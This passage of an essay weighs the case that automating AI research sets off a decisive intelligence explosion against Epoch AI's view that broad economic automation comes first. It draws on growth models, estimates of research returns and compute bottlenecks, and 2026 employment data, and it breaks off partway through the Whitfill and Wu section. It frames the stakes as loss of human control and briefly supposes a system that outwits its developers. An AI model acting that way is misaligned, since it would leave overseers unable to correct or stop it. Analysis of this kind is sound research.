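# The skeptical case that automating AI research is not a uniquely decisive threshold

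## The claim that automating AI research is the decisive threshold

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work that improves AI systems: proposing new algorithms, writing the code, running the tests and choosing what to try next. According to an argument about sixty years old, once machines can do all of this work, each better system will also be a better researcher and so speed up further progress. Many forecasts of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems whose actions matter greatly, depend on that event. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, and several growth economists think the event matters less than these forecasts imply, because chips are limited, experiments take time, and much of the economy that supplies AI companies with money and hardware would still depend on people.

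### From Good to *AI 2027*

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a problem about growth rates: how much more intelligence a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that full automation does not guarantee an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or the process may run short of an input that it cannot produce.

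By 2024 the argument had become a near-term forecast. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, published that year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that automated researchers could probably make ten years of algorithmic progress in less than one. He estimated that this would increase effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) by a factor of 100,000 or more, as large a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He named several possible bottlenecks, including limited compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms, and judged that none would definitely slow the process.

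*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, divides the automation of AI research into milestones. Its forecasters expect a system that matches the best human coders to speed up software progress about fivefold, and one that matches the best human researchers to speed it up 417-fold. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden report these figures in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a study for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

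The view that automating AI research is the decisive threshold combines three claims:

- The loop is strong. Automated researchers improve AI software so quickly that each improvement speeds up the next, even if nobody adds a single chip.
- The loop runs inside AI companies first. It goes most of its course before broad automation, the use of AI to do ordinary work across the economy, has changed much.
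- Loss of control comes abruptly. Capabilities outrun safeguards within months or less, and people get little warning and few chances to correct a mistake.

A reader can accept one of these claims and reject another. A strong loop might produce systems that excel at optimizing code but lag at most other work. People might also lose control gradually through broad automation, without any loop. The claims are often treated as one because a strong loop appears to support the other two. If software alone drives progress, the process needs neither new factories nor customers, and it can go fast. Most of the technical dispute is therefore about how strong the loop would be.

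### Chips, software and substitution

AI companies use their research chips to train models (training compute), test research ideas (experimental compute), and run trained models, including any that work as researchers (inference compute). Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while about 90% went to experiments, defined broadly as training that did not feed directly into a public product. Outsiders do not know how much goes to running AI researchers, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold over six months. When the stock of chips is fixed, these uses compete, because a chip running an automated researcher cannot run that researcher's experiment at the same time.

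Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from about 1.5-fold a year, for the main training phase of language models at small scale, to about tenfold, for all techniques together. They use threefold in their own calculation. Efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months at that rate, and about every three and a half months at the tenfold rate. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. When it comes from better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

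Whether a flood of automated labor can make up for a fixed supply of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1 the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output. Above 1 they are substitutes. Economists often combine two inputs, here research labor L and experimental compute E, into one measure of research effort R:

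R = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose labor and compute both start at 1, and automation multiplies labor 900-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and no amount of additional labor could raise it past 2. If σ is 1, effort is the square root of labor times compute, so it rises 30-fold. If σ is 2, it rises about 240-fold. The effect of automating research therefore depends heavily on σ, which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate for AI research in 2025, with inconclusive results.

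### The standard model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example of AI research feeding back into itself. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one takes half as many again as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. The threshold between slowing and accelerating progress is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

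Economists use a more general rule, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well effort adds up at any one moment, and is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, δ·R^λ·A^(−β), so with constant effort each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

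Steady progress under human research therefore takes ever more research effort. If effort grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. This ratio, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is useful because one can try to measure it before any automation happens, by comparing the growth of a field's output with the growth of its workforce.

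With automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, whereas better software does not create more human researchers. When R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows.

How sudden is the acceleration? Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months:

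| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Gain in the first year | Time to a roughly 1,000-fold gain | Total time of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 3.8-fold | 7.0 years | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.0-fold | 5.0 years | no limit |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 4.2-fold | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 5.2-fold | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |

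An explosion in the mathematical sense need not be sudden. At an r of 1.2, the model's efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date, but that date is seven and a half years away. After one year, nobody could use existing measurements to distinguish this path from exponential growth, or even from a fizzle.

The length of the first doubling and the gap between λ and β matter as much as r. The pace of the acceleration depends on the gap. If λ were 1 and r still 1.2, the series would end after about 4.6 years instead of 7.5. Every duration in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling, so if full automation cut that doubling from six months to one month, the 7.5 years would shrink to 15 months.

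### The case that the loop is strong

The positive case relies on such a cut. Training a frontier model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it, so a company with enough chips to train a model can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson put the number at probably hundreds of thousands as of early 2025 and expected many millions within a few years. They acknowledge that the first systems able to replace researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would then reduce the computation needed. They put the doubling time for software efficiency at about six months and guessed that the extra labor would shorten it to a month or two.

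Eth and Davidson give most attention to the objection that fixed experimental compute would limit software progress. Past software progress took place while the supply of chips was growing fast, and that growth may explain much of it. They reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. Abundant AI labor could catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and learn more from each result. Research could also shift toward techniques that need little compute, such as better prompting or better tools around an existing model. Researchers could learn from small runs, too. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This example is less persuasive than the others because OpenAI was predicting how one recipe would scale, which is easier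 than predicting which of several untried recipes will work best at full size.

Eth and Davidson also concede that returns to research may diminish more steeply with a fixed stock of chips than the historical record suggests. In the past, growing hardware let researchers work at new scales where nobody had yet looked for good algorithms, so they could find the easiest ones first. Without more chips, they would run out of new scales to search.

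They also consider that each new generation of models takes months to train. Part of every efficiency gain could go into shorter training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make a run a third as long and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. They conclude that retraining would more likely delay a software intelligence explosion than prevent one. Overall, they call such an explosion at least "decently likely" if hardware stays constant, and say nobody can be confident either way.

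### Estimates of r

The most careful measurements of r come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods by researchers then at Epoch AI. They applied the Jones model to five kinds of software, and they give 90% ranges for four of them and a standard error for the fifth, chess. The last column shows the results of a cruder method, which divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input.

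| Field | Measure of research input | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Growth rates divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | tests run per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
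| Linear programming | authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes 1. Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the open-source engine Stockfish between 2013 and 2024 and daily counts of tests. Its estimate of 0.83 is little more than one standard error below 1, so the data cannot rule out a value above 1. The result also depends heavily on the method. Dividing Stockfish's annual efficiency growth of 55% by the 23% annual growth in tests gives 2.4, but this simple division is valid only under conditions that the engine's history does not meet. One large jump in efficiency, in 2020, came from a switch to a neural network for judging positions.

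The estimates for the other fields rest on much less evidence. For each field, Erdil and colleagues combined a deliberately vague starting assumption about r with a single average rate of progress over four to 21 years. They stress that this is too little data to test whether the model fits. They could test the fit for the productivity of the whole US economy, the case the model was built for, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on progress.

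The estimate of r also depends on which input is measured. The number of people who publish on a subject usually grows more slowly than the number working at the frontier, and slower input growth yields a higher r. Cunningham and colleagues use data on the leading AI companies, where staff and chips have both grown roughly threefold a year, compare this with software progress of threefold a year, and get an r of about 1. The chess estimate uses the number of experiments as its input, not the number of people, and a fixed stock of chips would limit the number of experiments in a software intelligence explosion.

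Both Forethought studies start from the vision estimate and adjust it. Eth and Davidson first raise it, because measures of training efficiency miss improvements made after training and miss new capabilities, and arrive at a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for constant hardware. Davidson and Houlden make the steps explicit:

1. They begin with 1.4 for computer vision.
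2. They double it to 2.8, on the ground that a more efficient training process buys a smarter model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one.
3. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools.
4. They cut it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing.
5. They cut it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new hardware scales to explore. The size of the cut comes from comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition, a doubling every nine months and a doubling every 16.
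6. They cut it to 1.2 because software will have moved closer to its ultimate limits by the time full automation arrives.

Davidson and Houlden's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance that r exceeds 1 at about 60%. They have a reason for each step, but several steps are guesses about unmeasured quantities, and they are large compared with the margin by which 1.2 exceeds the threshold. Without the doubling in the second step, the estimate would be 0.6. They also run a check that leaves out capability gains and get a value between 1 and 2, but that check omits the deductions for constant hardware too. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1 because the evidence is too weak to show whether r is above or below it.

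### How much progress in how little time

Davidson and Houlden then ask how dramatic the process would be. In their definition of full automation, 30 equally able AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company, and each system thinks 30 times as fast, which gives the 900-fold increase in labor used in the example above. They hold compute constant and assume that nobody pauses to check safety or understand the results. They run many simulations, varying four quantities: r; the diminishing returns to parallel work; the immediate speed-up of software progress at full automation (between 2 and 32, with a median of 8); and the distance to the limits of software (between 6 and 16 further factors of ten in efficiency).

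About 60% of the simulations fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% fit more than ten. These are years of overall progress at the recent pace. The researchers assume that chips and software each contributed half of that progress, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. They describe three years of overall progress as roughly the distance from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. They call the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise against putting much faith in the specific numbers.

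Much of this result comes from the initial speed-up. If full automation sped up software progress once and the pace then stayed constant, without feedback, a speed-up above six would be enough for three years of progress in one, and a speed-up above 20 would be enough for ten. On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions about the initial speed-up, the chances of these are about 60% and 17%, close to the 57% and 18% in their full simulations. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. The chance of three years' progress within four months is about 21% at a constant pace and 41% in the simulations.

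This matters for the dispute because the evidence for the initial speed-up, unlike the evidence for r, consists largely of researchers' own guesses. Five researchers, asked how much such a workforce would accelerate AI progress overall, gave answers between twofold and 20-fold. Davidson and Houlden's economic formula gives a 15-fold speed-up of software progress, but it sets σ at 1, an assumption they flag as important. If σ were 0.5, and labor and experimental compute were equally important at the outset, 900 times the labor would not quite double the pace, and the speed-up would fall below the bottom of their range.

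Davidson and Houlden's forecast is moderate by the standards of the literature. They give roughly a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median scenario of *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky allowed in 2013 for an explosion lasting anywhere from years to seconds, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it plausible that AI could go from human-level to superintelligent within days or weeks. The more skeptical writers include Ege Erdil, a co-author of the estimates of r, and Matthew Barnett, who doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than a single tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

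## Epoch AI's case that automation will spread across the economy first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, disputed the claim that the feedback loop in AI research would come before broad automation in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They were responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all named faster research and development (R&D) as a main benefit of AI.

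Erdil and Barnett argue that research contributes less to economic growth than people assume, so most demand for AI will come from ordinary work, and that a system able to take over a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs. They conclude that automation will spread widely and visibly before AI research takes off. Both have since left Epoch AI and founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. They have a commercial interest in the thesis, since the company's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, says it will build training environments and data to enable "the full automation of the economy".

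### The share of growth that comes from research

From 1988 to 2022, US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. About 0.8 points of this was growth in total factor productivity, the part that additional labor and capital do not explain. Erdil and Barnett estimate the share that research accounts for as follows:

1. Official figures attribute about 0.2 points a year to R&D that private firms pay for.
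2. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023) that government-funded R&D accounts for about a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity since the Second World War. A quarter of 0.8 is another 0.2 points.
3. All R&D together therefore contributes about 0.4 points, or roughly 20% of labor productivity growth.

Around half of the 1.9 points came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per worker. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques explain much of the rest.

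The 0.2 in the first step measures only the value that one firm's research creates for other firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the figure, cautions that a full account must also include the direct benefits to the firm that did the research. A separate series from the Bureau, *Private Business Sector* (2026), puts the contribution of R&D intensity to labor productivity at between 0.0 and 0.5 points in each year from 2020 to 2024, or 0.24 on average. If that average held for the whole period, adding it would raise the share of research from about a fifth to about a third.

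Erdil and Barnett then compare research with labor in general. In the United States, the elasticity of output with respect to labor is about 0.6, so 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%. They think this is probably around five times the elasticity for R&D, which would then be near 0.12. With these elasticities, doubling all labor would raise output by about 52%, and doubling all R&D would raise it by about 9%. American spending follows the same pattern. Firms and households put about $5 trillion a year into capital investment and $1 trillion into private R&D, and employers pay about 20 times as much for labor in general as for research labor. Erdil and Barnett conclude that anyone who wants to create the most economic value should automate whatever the economy now pays most for.

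This comparison works for the total value of automation, but the result is different while AI workers are scarce. Suppose the first AI workers can do as much work as the entire existing research workforce, which makes up about a twentieth of all labor measured by pay. Spreading them across the economy would raise output by about 3%. Using them for research would double the research workforce and eventually raise output by up to 9%, though the need for equipment would reduce that gain somewhat. So even on Erdil and Barnett's numbers, society might gain more by using the first AI workers for research.

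Epoch AI argues that firms doing research capture only a small part of its benefits, so they have more reason to use AI for ordinary tasks. This argument is persuasive for biology or materials science, but less so for an AI company's research on its own models, because the company sells the improved models.

Erdil and Barnett also consider that the historical data may understate the effect of research. Even if R&D drove all growth in total factor productivity, as Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed in 2020, the elasticity for R&D would be about 0.3, half that of labor.

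### What a research job requires

Erdil and Barnett argue that research does not consist mainly of abstract reasoning, which is what current models do best. If it did, AI might automate research early. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists perform from O*NET, a US occupational survey, and judged whether a system could do each one with purely linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities, including writing and coding. They concluded that it could do only six: standardizing drug dosages, teaching, writing articles, writing grant applications, and two kinds of consultation with other professionals. Of these, only standardizing dosages was among the five most important tasks. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need reasoning alone, those that need complex computer use, and those that need a person to be physically present.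 It placed much of the work in the last two groups.

Three of the eight tasks that failed were handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating laboratory instruments. AI researchers do nothing comparable, because they run their experiments on computers. They do plan and direct studies, which was another of the failed tasks. The exercise therefore shows that the need for robots or human hands would limit the automation of medical science, but for AI research, Erdil and Barnett's case depends on the other abilities they list: acting independently, coordinating with others, and keeping a long project coherent.

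In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Barnett explained why they expect these abilities to come late. They drew on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. People differ enormously at chess, and programs needed roughly 100,000 times more computing to go from the level of a club player to that of a world champion. Erdil took this wide gap as a sign that evolution never optimized the human brain for chess. Nearly everyone, by contrast, can assemble furniture or adjust a plan when something goes wrong, which suggests that evolution heavily optimized the brain for such abilities and that they will be hard to match with machines. His example was a model that had learned from countless online guides how to play an old Pokémon game but still needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

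Erdil also admitted two errors in the forecasts he made in November 2023. He had expected models to take about twice as long as they did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also thought the leading companies might need ten years to reach annual revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion, but now expected them to do so by 2028 or 2029. He considered the revenue error more informative, because revenue measures useful work more directly than performance in mathematics does.

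Daniel Paleka reached the opposite conclusion about AI research in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). He wrote that much of a researcher's time goes to turning instructions into code, running experiments, fixing small failures, finding bugs and watching for anomalies in the data. People do all of this by typing, so a company can record its own researchers at work and train models to imitate them. For many of these tasks, it can also check automatically whether the model succeeded. Paleka agreed that nobody really knows how to train for research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying, but he thought companies could speed up research a great deal by leaving that part to people. On this view, difficulty with long projects would delay the last stage of automating AI research, but most of the routine work would be automated early.

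### "Diffuse and salient"

Erdil and Barnett predict that the takeoff will be "diffuse and salient", meaning that automation will transform a large share of the economy instead of staying within research, and that most people will notice it, for example because it displaces workers on a large scale. They expect AI to take on more and more tasks over several years or even decades, mainly because companies keep adding chips. They expect growth or technology to accelerate explosively only after a series of disruptive waves in labor markets.

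If automation spreads in this order, they argue, people will have lived through several rounds of job losses before the explosive phase. They therefore think it is a mistake to assume that public opinion about AI will stay as it is until shortly before that phase. Whether such early disruption would also make AI safer is a separate question.

The prediction is much more about the order of events than their dates. On the podcast, Erdil's median date for several consecutive years of economic growth above 5% was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away, but they agreed that most of AI's effect would come from automating ordinary labor.

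They concede a good deal to the other side:

- A technology that could automate all R&D, and that people used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth.
- If research effort were the only input to software progress, a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not. They consider one unlikely because experiments also need chips, but call the evidence poor and do not rule it out.
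- AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work, and economic growth could then reach ten times its present rate or more.

The dispute is therefore largely about sequence.

### Objections to the predicted order

Critics who responded online objected that economic value is a poor guide to strategic importance. Automating shops and offices might add more to national income than automating research, but a country that automated research on AI, chips, cyberattacks or weapons would gain more power over its rivals. Competing governments might therefore direct scarce AI labor to those fields first. The distinction also matters for loss of control, because a system that could outwit its developers would be dangerous even if it contributed almost nothing to measured output.

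AI research also has features that favor early automation. Researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them saves money even while AI labor is expensive. Few regulations require a person to do the work. Failed ideas use computing time but rarely injure anyone, so a system that is occasionally brilliant and often wrong can still be useful, as it could not be in surgery. AI companies also know this job better than any other and own detailed records of how their staff do it. Paleka argues further that every serious competitor is trying to automate AI research and has little reason to automate any other job except to earn or raise money. If so, workers in other fields would see slow change for years, then abrupt change once the companies had automated their own research.

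Erdil and Barnett can reply that research cannot advance far ahead of the economy that supports it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that the main limit on new treatments is the small size of the world economy, which lacks the infrastructure that transformative medicine would require. For AI research, the equivalent infrastructure is mostly chips, power and the industries that supply them. The reply therefore depends on the claim that software progress needs more chips.

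### GATE, the formal version

Epoch AI has also built a mathematical model in which automation and economic growth reinforce each other. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) connects three modules. In the first, investment buys chips and pays for research that makes hardware and software more efficient. In the second, the resulting computing power trains models that can do a growing share of all tasks, and runs copies of them as digital workers. In the third, digital workers, people and capital produce output, and part of that output goes back into AI. An imaginary planner sets the level of investment to maximize people's consumption over time.

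*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6 by default, so the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. Growth in the model still accelerates early. World output growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do roughly 50% to 70%. When Potlogea and Ho added investor uncertainty, underinvestment in research and workers who cannot switch tasks, the model still gave 12% growth when AI could do 40% of tasks.

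Potlogea and Ho do not believe the model's dates. With default settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project was a $500 billion commitment. In Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), the model's developers recommend using its results only as a qualitative description.

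GATE is most limited near full automation. It omits progress in technologies other than AI, partly because including it would, under many settings, make growth too explosive for the planner's problem to stay tractable. The developers therefore cannot tell whether growth would level off after full automation, as it does in many similar models, or keep accelerating. They also assume that AI without a body can replace people at every task, although many tasks would require robots. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought some of its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman speed or quality. He added that GATE does not seem to separate the chips used for research experiments from those used for training and running AI models.

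GATE also assumes that tasks differ only in how complex they are, which matters more for the question of what comes first. Economic incentives can affect how soon AI automates a task, but not the order in which tasks are automated. A company in the model therefore cannot choose to automate AI research before easier work, as the critics expect companies to do. Potlogea and Ho also say that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, is not possible in GATE, because software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% or more. GATE shows that broad automation could be enough to transform growth, but it does not test whether automating AI research would do so sooner.

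### The predicted order against the evidence of 2026

AI has spread across American business, but most firms use it lightly. Between 17% and 20% of businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Earlier figures are not comparable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function. By December 2026 the share had reached 25.0%, and it was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

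Counts of firms understate how many people encounter AI at work. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares the 18% of firms that had adopted AI by the end of 2025 with the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work that November. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it solely to assist people with tasks. Only 2% of firms had cut employment because of it.

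Payroll records confirm that total employment has held up. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed group about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In the data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. It comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them.

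Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the 19% as the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It is probably the best evidence so far of the kind of disruption that Erdil and Barnett predicted, though it affects one age group in some occupations.

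Companies have also attributed relatively few job cuts to AI. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 such cuts between May 2023 and October 2026, while American employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month. The count misses vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, but it also relies on the reasons companies choose to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, but the monthly number had fallen to 1,265 by October.

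The same Goldman economists estimate that construction employment tied to data centers has risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. Lichtenberg cautions against subtracting one figure from the other, because the construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend and the work ends when the buildings are finished. The increase fits Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI progress would depend on physical expansion. So far, however, AI's largest measurable effect on hiring has come from building data centers, and AI has not yet replaced many workers.

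Inside AI companies, automation has gone further. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* that engineers and researchers were delegating more and more of their work to AI, including routine research tasks such as launching experiments. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding is further evidence of this. So far, AI companies have automated a substantial part of their own work before AI has transformed ordinary jobs, which is the reverse of the order Erdil and Barnett expected. However, their prediction concerns the full automation of research, which no company has achieved.

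This leaves Epoch AI's growth accounting largely intact. It describes how economies have grown, and AI could still create most of its economic value in ordinary work even if companies automated research first. But market size is an unreliable guide to the order of automation, especially for coding. Coding is ordinary office work whose automation companies can sell to millions of customers, and it is also a large part of AI research. A company that automates coding to earn revenue therefore also speeds up its own research.

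The claim that research requires nearly every human ability has held up less well, at least for AI research. Companies have found large parts of the job that they can hand over to AI without first building a system that can do everything else. Change elsewhere may be slow because firms take years to reorganize around systems that could already do the work, so it does not show that AI is incapable of ordinary jobs. In that case, Erdil and Barnett would be right about what AI can do by the time it automates research, but wrong to expect that the public would already have felt the consequences.

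That makes "diffuse and salient" the part of their argument most open to challenge. AI use is fairly diffuse, but large-scale displacement is not yet salient. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that Goldman's Sarah Dong described AI's effect on the labor market as "increasingly visible in recent months", but the bank wrote in an August note that the effects were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. In November the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman expects about one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before displacement grows, and that one of its economists thinks up to 9% of workers could eventually lose their jobs during the transition. If AI companies fully automate their research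 before displacement grows, they will do so in an economy close to full employment, without the waves of job losses that Erdil and Barnett expected to come first.

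## Whitfill and Wu's estimate of whether AI labor can replace experimental compute

Even if AI companies automate their own research before the rest of the economy changes much, a shortage of chips may hold them back. Machine learning researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new training method will help, so they train models with it and compare the results, which takes experimental compute. A company can copy the software of an automated researcher at almost no cost, but more experimental compute requires chips that manufacturers have to build and data centers have to power.

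A skeptic can therefore accept that AI systems will do all the thinking in AI research and still doubt that progress would keep accelerating. Automated researchers would waste fewer experiments, but once they had eliminated the waste, the stock of chips would limit the pace of research. Because the easiest discoveries come first, each later one would take more experiments, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow. Tom Davidson rejects this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) but considers it the best objection to a software intelligence explosion.

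### How fixed compute limits the speed of research

Economists express the argument with the formula for research effort given earlier, which they call a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Research labor L and experimental compute E both equal 1 before automation, and the equal weights mean that they matter equally at that point. Now hold E at 1 and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the labor term disappears. Research effort approaches a ceiling:

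R_max = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

No number of researchers, however good, can raise effort above it. At a σ of 0.7 the exponent is 2.33 and the ceiling is about 5. At a σ of 0.83 (five sixths) the exponent is 5 and the ceiling is 32. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The table shows how much research effort rises for different amounts of labor, with compute fixed:

| σ | 10 times the labor | 900 times the labor | 100,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
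|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | 316 | no limit |

Davidson treats the speed of software progress as proportional to research effort, which implicitly sets λ, the exponent for diminishing returns to parallel work, to 1. A lower λ makes the limits on speed tighter. If λ is 0.5, a fivefold rise in effort speeds up progress only about 2.2-fold.

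Once effort reaches this ceiling, the growth rate of software efficiency depends only on how fast ideas get harder to find, and it falls with every improvement. Suppose automation has made progress five times as fast. If β, the exponent for the growing difficulty of ideas, is 0.5, a 25-fold gain in efficiency returns progress to its original speed. If β is 1, a fivefold gain is enough.

Epoch AI made this argument in 2025 with a σ of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that a software intelligence explosion would stall before efficiency rose tenfold, though it acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research. According to Forethought, economists' estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100.

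### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. They looked at what AI companies bought as prices changed. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will choose its mix of compute and staff according to

ln(E/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

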